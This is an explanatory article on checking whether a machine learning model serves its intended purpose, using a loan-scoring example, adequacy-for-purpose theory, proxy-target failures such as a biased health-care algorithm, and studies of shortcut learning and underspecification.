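# Checking that a machine learning model serves its intended purpose by explaining how it works as a whole

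## What the check asks and the terms it uses

People build a machine learning model to do a job, such as estimating who will repay a loan. Those responsible for the model can check whether the way it works serves that job. A model can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with its job, then go wrong when circumstances change, so this check differs from measuring how often the model is right. One way to check is to explain how the whole model turns inputs into outputs and compare that explanation with the purpose its builders had in mind.

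Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, separate the "what" of a problem from the "how". The "what" is getting from the input to the right answer. The "how" is the way a system arrives at its answer, including the cues it relies on. They argue that the "how" matters more for a robust system. They also point out that ordinary training does not prevent a model from relying on a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the available data but is irrelevant to the task.

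In an invented example, a bank has records of 1,000 loan applicants and knows which of them later defaulted (stopped repaying). It also knows each applicant's income, existing debt, payment history, and the code of the branch that handled the application. The bank uses these records to train a scorer, a model that takes the same four facts about a new applicant and estimates the risk of default.

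### Models, training and held-out tests

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for fitting a model to them. The fitting produces something like the rules that a programmer would write by hand in ordinary software. *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines a model as something that a learning algorithm produces from training data and that generates predictions from patterns in its inputs.

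A model's input features are the facts that go into it, and the loan scorer has four. The training target is what the model learns to predict, here whether an applicant defaulted. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it converts features into a prediction. A training algorithm usually sets these, rather than a developer by hand. In a common form of training, the algorithm makes a prediction for each example, measures how far the prediction is from the known target, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. It repeats this many times.

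A model can do well on its training examples by fitting accidental patterns in them, yet do badly on new ones. Engineers call this overfitting. To check for it, the bank might run a held-out test, training its scorer on most of the 1,000 applicants and measuring the errors on the rest. This gives a fair estimate of how often the scorer will be wrong about further applicants, provided they resemble the ones in the records. However, the test only counts errors, and two scorers that work quite differently can make the same number of them.

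### Why some models are opaque

The simplest version of the loan scorer is a sum:

score = a + b × income + c × debt + d × payment history + (an amount for the branch)

Here a, b, c and d are parameters, and each branch has its own amount. A loan officer could read this formula on paper. If the branch amounts are all close to zero, the branch code hardly affects the score, and if one is large, anyone can see which branch it belongs to.

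A neural network is much harder to read. It consists of many small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output then goes to units in the next layer. A modest network with four inputs, two middle layers of 100 units each and one output score has 10,701 parameters, and large language models have many billions.

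A model is opaque when people cannot follow its workings by reading its parameters, even if the parameters are not secret. Neural networks are the best-known case. Anyone with the file can print all the weights, but a reader cannot say what a single weight means, because its effect depends on which other units are active, and this changes from one applicant to the next. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) also counts random forests and XGBoost as black boxes. Both combine many decision trees, each of which a person could follow on its own.

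Older artificial intelligence programs used rules that people could read. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and recommended treatment using if–then rules that its developers wrote with the help of specialists. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate Explanation Program that showed physicians which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. But according to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the rules condensed deeper models of disease without stating them, so a physician could see which rule applied but not why it was sound. A trained neural network has no such written rules, and by the 1990s researchers were already looking for ways to understand what these networks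 had learned.

### Validation and verification

Engineers have long distinguished two ways of judging a system, validation and verification. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the usual formula, from 1984, to the software engineer Barry Boehm. In validation, engineers ask "am I building the right product?" and in verification they ask "am I building the product right?"

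Verification compares a system with its written specification, while validation compares it with the need that the specification was supposed to capture. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), which draws on an explanation written for NASA in the 1990s, presents verification as fairly objective, because it requires no judgement if the documents are precise enough. Validation does require judgement, because someone must assess how well the system meets a real-world need.

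A specification for the loan scorer might require a score between 0 and 1, an answer within a second, and an error rate below some limit in a held-out test. A scorer could meet all these requirements, and so pass verification, but still sort people largely by the branch where they applied. Validation checks whether the scorer does what the bank wanted, which depends on things the specification left out, such as whether the bank means to judge applicants by their own finances.

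A reply posted beneath the NASA-derived article attributes most software-related accidents to failed validation, meaning that the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have foreseen. The reply gives no figures, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's opinion. The article also cautions against relying too heavily on the distinction between verification and validation. Climate models have no detailed specifications because scientists build them by repeated refinement, so definitions that depend on a specification make little sense for them. Trained models are similar. A bank can specify how accurate its scorer should be, but nobody writes a specification of the rule that training will produce, so there is no document against which to verify that rule.

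More recent definitions emphasise use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of validation from the ISO 9000 standard, which defines it as confirming by objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Requiring objective evidence is compatible with treating validation as a matter of judgement. Everyone can agree on the evidence that the branch code raises an applicant's score by a certain amount, but it takes judgement to decide whether the bank's purpose allows it.

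Banks already do work of this kind. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators to replace guidance from 2011, divides model validation into three components:

- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened in the world.
- The review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, its assumptions and the choice of data. For some models, the regulators suggest, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical here than an evaluation of the underlying theory.
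- Ongoing monitoring follows the model's performance as products, clients and markets change.

A default scorer fits the regulators' definition of a model, but their guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI. They note that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when people misuse it. An explanation of how the whole model works is mainly part of the review of conceptual soundness. A held-out test is closer to outcomes analysis, and a bank that did only outcomes analysis would have completed only part of a validation.

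A supplier can verify a system against a client's specification without knowing much about the people who will use it. Validating the system requires knowing the use, the setting and the client's needs, as NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) makes clear. End users who know the situation often lack the developer's technical knowledge, and a developer who understands a model in depth may not know how customers will use it. Comparing a model's workings with its purpose takes both kinds of knowledge, so it will often need people from both groups.

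The official definitions of validation and verification for AI are not settled. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on how to define them, with its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Explaining the whole model or one output

Martens and colleagues follow the usual terminology, in which global methods aim to explain a model's overall behaviour and local methods explain specific predictions.

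A global account of the loan scorer might be that the score rises with debt, more steeply for people on low incomes, and falls with a good payment history. It might also include that applications from a few branches get a higher score whatever the applicant's finances. A local explanation covers one applicant, and might be that this person's score was high because of two missed payments and that the branch code made no difference. Both can be true of the same scorer, but someone who had only the local explanation would not learn about the branches. Since a purpose normally covers all the cases a model is meant for, the check relies mainly on a global account.

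Both kinds of explanation describe the model, but people can easily mistake them for claims about the world. Martens and colleagues illustrate this with two questions a rejected applicant might ask: why the system denied the credit, and why the applicant is not creditworthy. An explanation of the scorer can answer the first. It may show that a branch code raises the score, but it cannot show that applying at that branch makes anyone more likely to default. The code may stand in for something else, such as the kind of customer the branch attracts.

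Standards documents use separate words for the two kinds of understanding, but which word refers to which kind varies between documents. In its 2020 guidelines, ISO/IEC defines interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works", and explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". By these definitions, a global account supports interpretability and a local explanation supports explainability. The match is slightly inexact, because "the underlying technology" could mean neural networks in general as well as the particular network being checked.

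NIST uses the words almost the other way round. In its 2023 framework, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability refers to the meaning of the system's output given its intended purpose. ISO/IEC's later *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability for everything that helps a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A vendor's claim that its model is "explainable" therefore means very little until the vendor specifies what it can explain, and to whom. The terms "global account" and "local explanation" are less open to misunderstanding.

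### The steps of the check

The check has six steps.

1. Write down the purpose as a list of statements about the model's workings that could turn out to be false.
2. Decide whether held-out tests and other measurements of the model's outputs already settle the question.
3. Choose between a global account and local explanations, according to what one needs to know.
4. Obtain the account, either by reading the model, by studying how its outputs vary with its inputs, or by examining the inside of the network.
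5. Test the account for faithfulness, which is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes.
6. Compare the account with the written purpose and reach a verdict on whether the model is fit for it.

Someone can carry out all six carefully and still miss a fault. To measure how often this happens, researchers run planted-fault experiments, in which they build a known fault into a model and count how often a method, or a person using it, finds the fault.

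## Writing down the purpose so that a model can fail it

The check begins with a written purpose specific enough that a model could fail to serve it. For a bank, "estimate credit risk" is too loose, because almost any model that does better than guessing would satisfy it. The bank also has to state whose risk it means, over what period, for which decision, and on what grounds it is willing to judge people.

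### What makes a model adequate for a purpose

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with climate models and other simulations. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. On the rival view, a model is better the more accurately and completely it represents its target, and the ideal is a perfect copy. Parker writes mainly about scientific models but intends her definitions to cover other tools too.

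She takes a purpose to be a goal, which can include a constraint on how someone reaches it. A forecaster may want to predict an event correctly and also "for roughly the right reasons", by taking account of the main factors that cause it. If the bank wants only accurate predictions, a scorer that makes them in an odd way has not failed, but how it makes them matters if the bank also wants to judge applicants by their own finances.

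Parker gives two definitions of adequacy:

- A model is adequate in a single instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to work out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and gets the right answer. The model was adequate that time, even if the same method would often fail on other questions.
- A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a storm surge model with which forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict whether the sea will pass hazardous levels in the next 48 hours.

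A bank that scores thousands of applicants needs a model that is adequate for a type of use. The bank must choose a minimum probability of success, which depends partly on what is at stake. Parker also defines fitness, which comes in degrees and suits goals that can be achieved more or less well, such as ranking applicants by risk.

A type of use includes the people who use the model, their method and their circumstances, so adequacy depends on all of these as well as on the target and the goal. Parker mentions a model whose equations are very accurate but so complex that its users cannot pick out the explanation they wanted. Another model contains a simplification that amplifies common errors in the starting data, but it would work well if scientists estimated those data differently. Similarly, the loan scorer might stop being adequate, even with the same parameters, if the bank trained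 it on incomes that staff had checked against payslips and then moved it to a website where applicants type in their own.

An accurate representation should match good observations wherever someone looks, but a model that is adequate for prediction may contain large errors that cancel out. An error in one part is therefore not necessarily evidence that the model is inadequate. There is often more than one way to build an adequate model, so an evaluator needs a hypothesis about how the model does its job before saying how each part should behave. Evaluators should derive each expectation about a model's workings from its purpose, rather than from an idea of what a sensible model looks like.

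Sometimes an evaluator can judge whether a model will serve its purpose from a single fact about how it was built. Parker points out that if a climate model does not represent internal ocean dynamics, an evaluator can be very confident that it will not show how those dynamics will change as the planet warms.

### Objections to judging models by purpose

One of the four objections Parker answers is that the view asks too much, since evaluators must consider so many things together that they will often be unable to reach a conclusion. Katzav, a critic of the view, proposed in 2014 that scientists instead assess climate models on whether their results are real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, though an easier one, and that evaluators can generally turn to an easier purpose when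 the original is too demanding. This is a good reply as long as people then use the model only for the easier purpose. A bank that cannot show that its scorer works in a recession can still claim that the scorer ranks applicants in ordinary years, but the bank should stop relying on it when a recession arrives.

Another objection is that scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation. Parker allows that this can be a purpose too. Critics might also complain that her view counts users' mistakes against a good model. She answers that the judgment applies only to that use, and that the best remedy may be to change the method rather than the model. The last worry is that talking about purposes obscures the value of accuracy. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but practical flaws, such as slowness, can also stop scientists from achieving their goals.

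Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, propose evaluating data, like models, by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this approach can fail when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them, using microbiome research as an example.

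The argument is about data, not predictive models, but a trained model depends on its data. The bank's collections department might record a default whenever a borrower is 90 days late, because its accounts require that. The team training the scorer wants to know who will fail to repay. The department's records could suit the accounts but be a poor guide to repayment, and the collections staff could hardly have checked them for a purpose they didn't know about. The training team knows the purpose but may not know how the department made the records. A written purpose at least gives both groups something to compare the records with.

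### The wish, the proxy target and the use

People stating a model's purpose can easily confuse what the users want, what the model learns to predict, and what people do with its output. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It trains the scorer to predict recorded default, which is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the users care about. Loan officers might then use the score to refuse applications or to set interest rates. A score that ranks applicants correctly may be good enough for refusing the riskiest, but setting rates also requires the estimated risks to be roughly accurate.

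The best-known case of a proxy target going wrong comes from US health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms, with data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the target its makers had trained it on.

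The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

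Black and White patients to whom the algorithm gave similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The results for health were very different. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Accurate predictions of cost understated Black patients' needs because less money is spent on their care than on that of equally ill White patients. With the number of chronic illnesses held constant, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year.

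Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made many of the actual enrolment decisions, but they barely corrected the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

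The researchers then trained three new models the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
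| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models predicted the others' targets reasonably well, so someone who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index of cost and health, the measured bias fell by 84%.

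The original algorithm did what its makers trained it to do but still failed its purpose. An explanation of how it worked might not have exposed this, because someone who expected it to predict cost well and ignore race would have found that it did both. The researchers found the fault by comparing its scores with a separate measure of what the health systems wanted, which they could do only because they distinguished need from cost. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) now includes an explicit question for developers of health models about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

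### What a test score supports

Psychologists have long used validity theory when a measurement stands in for something else. They developed it for intelligence tests and exams, and it sets out what must be true before anyone may draw a given conclusion from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. A measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

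Their procedure has four steps: state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They describe five kinds of inference, which would look like this for the loan scorer:

| Inference | Claim about the scorer | What needs separate support |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will err about as often on further applicants of the same kind as it did in the held-out test. | The test records are independent of the model, come from the same population as the further applicants, and are numerous enough. |
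| Extrapolation | It will err about as often on other data, such as applicants in another region. | Its performance holds up across related populations and tasks, and one measure of error is informative about others. |
| Conceptualisation | It is this good at judging who will repay. | Recorded default captures the task, the records represent the relevant kinds of applicant, and the measure of error reflects success. |
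| Predictability | No scorer could do much better. | Analysts have tried diverse models on enough data and have measured the relevant features. |
| Decision | The bank should refuse applicants above a certain score. | The rule serves the bank's goal, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects. |

Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate narrowing a conclusion with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by the original method, the classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better evidence of which classifier is best than of how often any of them will be wrong elsewhere.

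In these terms, the health algorithm's predictions of cost generalised well, but predicting cost did not capture the task of finding need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), however, argues that a conventional validity evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model. That seems right if the evaluators set out to measure the use of health care. If they had written down "need" instead, they would have had to ask whether cost captures it for patients with unequal access to care. How much validity theory helps therefore depends on how the purpose is stated.

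All five inferences concern how well a model performs or what people should do with it. A claim such as "the scorer judges applicants by their own finances" is about how the model works, and needs different evidence.

### Who sets the purpose

Parker's view leaves open whose purpose should count when people disagree. Under European law, the provider's purpose counts. Point 12 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as what its provider means people to use it for, and in what setting and under what conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales claims all count as evidence of this. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change this definition.

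The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. A bank that builds a scorer and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it sets the purpose itself. If the bank buys the scorer instead, the vendor sets the purpose, and claims in the vendor's brochure help define it.

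The definition matters in practice because, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains, the intended purpose is generally the key criterion for deciding whether a system is high-risk, and so subject to the Act's stricter requirements. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the high-risk uses whose rules the EU has postponed. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the trade body Leaseurope (2026). The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is closer to Parker's adequacy than to an error rate.

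Letting the provider set the purpose makes it clear what to check, but it also lets the provider choose a purpose that its system already meets. The health algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and it failed at that. If the manufacturer had promised only to predict next year's costs, the same algorithm would have succeeded, and hospitals that used it to choose patients would have been using it outside its stated purpose. The Act partly covers such cases with a separate category, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A bank that buys a scorer should therefore write down its own purpose for it and compare that with the vendor's before checking anything else. US regulators, in their 2026 guidance on model risk, also ask for a clear statement of purpose.

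### An expectation list for the loan scorer

The bank in the running example might write its purpose like this:

> The scorer estimates the chance that a new applicant for a personal loan will stop repaying within two years. Loan officers at every branch use it to decide whether to lend. It bases each estimate on the applicant's own finances and covers people who have never borrowed before. The bank will retrain it every year on newer records.

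The next step is to go through the stated purpose phrase by phrase and ask how the scorer would have to work to satisfy each one. The answers make up the bank's expectation list. In the list below, the score is the estimated chance of default in per cent, so one point is one percentage point. The thresholds are invented.

| Concern | Expectation | Finding that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| An input that must matter | Missed payments raise the score substantially. | Changing a clean payment history to three missed payments adds less than 5 points for most applicants. |
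| An input that must not matter | The branch code has no effect when the applicant's finances stay the same. | Changing only the branch code moves any applicant's score by more than 1 point. |
| Direction of effect: debt | With income and payment history fixed, more debt never lowers the score. | The score falls as debt rises, anywhere in the range of debts that applicants have. |
| Direction of effect: income | With debt and payment history fixed, more income never raises the score. | The score rises as income rises, anywhere in the range of incomes that applicants have. |
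| Cases it must cover | For first-time borrowers, the scorer relies on income and debt. | First-time borrowers with very different finances get nearly the same score, or an empty payment history has the same effect as missed payments. |
| Stability over time | The scorer works in much the same way after each yearly retraining. | The effect of an input reverses, doubles or halves from one year to the next. |

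The bank should set the thresholds before anyone examines the scorer, because people who have seen how a model works can easily find reasons why it was bound to work that way.

The expectations do not all have the same basis. The one about the branch code comes from the bank's decision to judge people by their own finances, and it stands even if ignoring the branch code makes the predictions less accurate. The two about direction rest on beliefs about borrowers that might be wrong. Some people may have large debts because other lenders have already found them reliable, and lower scores for them would reflect a real pattern. If the scorer fails either of these two expectations, the bank has to find out whether the model or the expectation is mistaken. The stability expectation needs similar care, because a change in the economy could alter what predicts default. It helps to write the reason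 for each expectation beside it.

A list like this also cannot include every input that should not matter. The bias checklist describes a stroke-risk model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. They had no bearing on strokes and only identified people who used a lot of health care. Hardly anyone would think to write "sinusitis must not matter" in advance. If a model has more than a handful of inputs, a sensible general rule is that any input with a large effect and no stated reason must be explained before the model can pass.

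Expectations about how the model works also cannot show that the training target was a good choice. To show that, the bank needs a separate statement about its records, for example that "default" means the same thing at every branch. Suppose staff at one branch phone late payers, who then usually pay, while staff at the other branches wait 90 days and record a default. The branch code would then help to predict recorded default even if customers were equally reliable everywhere. The bank can test the statement by comparing how branches handle late payments, without examining the model.

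### Models without a single purpose

Such a list is harder to write for large language models. The EU AI Act describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve a variety of purposes, so there may be no single use to derive expectations from. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, the system's intended purpose counts as high-risk if the provider's instructions, documentation and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This classification determines which rules apply, but gives an evaluator little idea of how the model should work.

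Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and in October 2026 reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

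A document of this kind can yield many expectations about how a model behaves. For example, an evaluator can ask the model questions with known answers and count the false statements. The document yields far fewer expectations about how the model works. The loan scorer has four named inputs, and the bank can state what each should do, whereas a language model takes in text of any kind, and no particular word or phrase corresponds to "honesty". The values can also conflict. Care for a user might be a reason to soften bad news and honesty a reason to state it plainly, so an evaluator often has no fixed direction of effect to write down. OpenAI's move from detailed rules towards judgement may suit the models, but it leaves evaluators with fewer definite statements to test.

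Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that to infer a hidden trait or capability from test scores, researchers need a theory of what it is and how it relates to other traits and capabilities. They also need test data that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. For language models, they add, it is still unclear how anything like cognition works or whether it is comparable to human cognition. Without such a theory, an evaluator checking that "the model is honest" does not know what to look for inside the network.

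Researchers can still form some expectations about how a model works internally. For instance, they could expect an honest model not to assert something that it internally represents as false. To test this, they would have to find out how the network represents truth and falsehood.

It is often easier to check the model for one deployment at a time, much as Parker suggests falling back on a more achievable purpose. If the bank uses a language model only to summarise loan applications for its officers, it can write down that the summary should depend on the documents in the file and not on the applicant's name. The model fails if changing only the name changes the summary's description of the applicant's finances.

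## Deciding whether test results are enough

Once the bank has written down its purpose, the easiest evidence to get is the result of a held-out test, which it has probably run already. A model can do well on this test and still not serve its purpose, because the held-out records usually come from the same source as the training records and contain the same accidental patterns.

Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 applicants came through its Harbour branch. A nearby factory closed during the years the records cover, many of these borrowers lost their jobs, and 40 of them defaulted. Of the other 900 applicants, 90 (10%) defaulted. A scorer that adds 30 points for the Harbour branch will look accurate in a held-out test, because the held-out Harbour applicants lived through the same closure. If a new employer then moves in and defaults at Harbour fall to 10%, the scorer will overstate the risk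 there by about 30 points.

### Shortcuts and the Clever Hans effect

Using the branch code like this is a shortcut. Researchers also call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous around 1900 because it seemed to do arithmetic. The horse was actually picking up cues from its master.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories that researchers used in a classification competition. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The other was a neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

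On horses, the two were almost equally good. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45 and the network 81.60, which was not a statistically significant difference. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain a horse above those that don't, and 100 is perfect.)

The researchers then used a method that divides a classifier's output among the pixels of an image and displays the result as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The collection's makers had gathered the images automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed the tags for many years.

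Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images to confirm what the heatmap suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

The tag cannot account for the whole score, since most horse photographs had none. Many of the untagged ones came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The test photographs had the same tags, hurdles and water as the training photographs, so relying on these features improved the classifier's test score.

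The network had also learned a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by plain blue padding at the borders of the images. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others. They missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps by hand and found it only with a method that groups heatmaps from a whole collection.

Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people. It didn't use the flippers, but nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. This scores well in the video game, but a real pinball machine would soon have registered a tilt.

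Models trained on unlabelled data can also learn shortcuts. Developers train these models to represent or group data, and often build other models on top of them, so a shortcut could affect everything built on the original model. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann and colleagues found that even leading methods can group images by irrelevant features. Biecek and Samek, in *Model Science* (2025), give embedded text and high-frequency noise as examples of such features.

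*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a related experiment with an anomaly detector, a model that learns what ordinary data look like and flags whatever differs. The researchers used ImageNet photographs as the ordinary images and horses as the anomalies. The detector gave high scores to the watermarks, bars, grids and fences. According to the paper, the model had no way to determine that these features, which separated the training images well, would be unwanted in use.

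### Two medical cases

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trying to detect the disease from chest X-rays often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks on data combined in this way. The networks were very accurate on held-out X-rays from the same collections, but much less so on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on features unrelated to disease, such as text markers near the edge of an image.

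Jouaiti and Ma (2026) report in *All I Hear is Noise?* that when Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays, some models detected COVID-19 just as well as before. These models must have used other cues, because the disease shows in the lungs.

Researchers hope to detect illnesses such as Parkinson's disease from a person's voice, and train classifiers on a few widely used sets of recordings. One study of such a set, the Pitt corpus, detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma later ran a similar check on five other sets and reported the results in September 2026.

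They trained the same type of classifier on the full recordings, on the first second only, and on the parts where software detected no speech. About 80% of the speakers were in the training data, and the rest were in the test data. The table gives the results for one of three ways of turning sound into numbers, without noise removal. The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

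| Recordings | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | Full recording | First second | No speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

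Everyone in the UCLASS recordings stutters, so there was no diagnosis to predict. The result shows that background sound can reveal where someone made a recording. If a study recorded patients and healthy volunteers in different rooms, a classifier could tell them apart without using any sign of illness.

The evidence from the other four sets varies in strength. For TORGO, the parts without speech gave scores between 0.82 and 0.90 across the three methods, at least as good as the scores from the full recordings. Loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, was the most important feature in one analysis. But when Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, the score without speech was still 0.92, so there must be other cues. TORGO has only 15 speakers, though, so the test included about three people.

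In the depression study, about 76% of the participants were not depressed, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a group with those proportions. The actual score of 0.74 is not much better, so the classifier may have learned little from either the speech or the silence. For MDVR-KCL, scores without speech ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 depending on how the researchers processed the sound. Such a wide range is unsurprising in a test on about seven people.

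Jouaiti and Ma show that shortcuts are available in some of these recordings, but they say that their study does not identify the cues or show that all of the classifiers' performance comes from them. To find out whether a particular diagnostic model uses a shortcut, someone has to examine that model.

### Equal test scores, different models

In the Harbour example, the shortcut improves the test score, so training will tend to produce a scorer that uses it. But often the training data do not favour one way of working over another. If almost everyone with missed payments had applied at the same branch, a scorer could rely on either the payment history or the branch code and do equally well in the test.

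*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which one the developers get. One such detail is the random seed, a number that sets things like the model's starting parameters.

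Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The resulting models performed almost equally well on the standard test images, classifying 75.9% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then tested all 50 models on altered copies of the images. On heavily pixelated images, the average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large as on the unaltered images. A model's accuracy on the unaltered images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. The standard deviation was smaller for other alterations, such as 0.3 points when only the brightness changed. It was 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a collection of images that show everyday objects in unusual settings, but any two of the models gave different answers for about 51% of those images,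 compared with 16% on the standard test.

Accuracy on pixelated photographs may not matter to many users, but D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a medical model. They trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them estimated risk similarly for the four familiar camera types but quite differently for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the researchers calculated that chance was unlikely to explain the larger differences.

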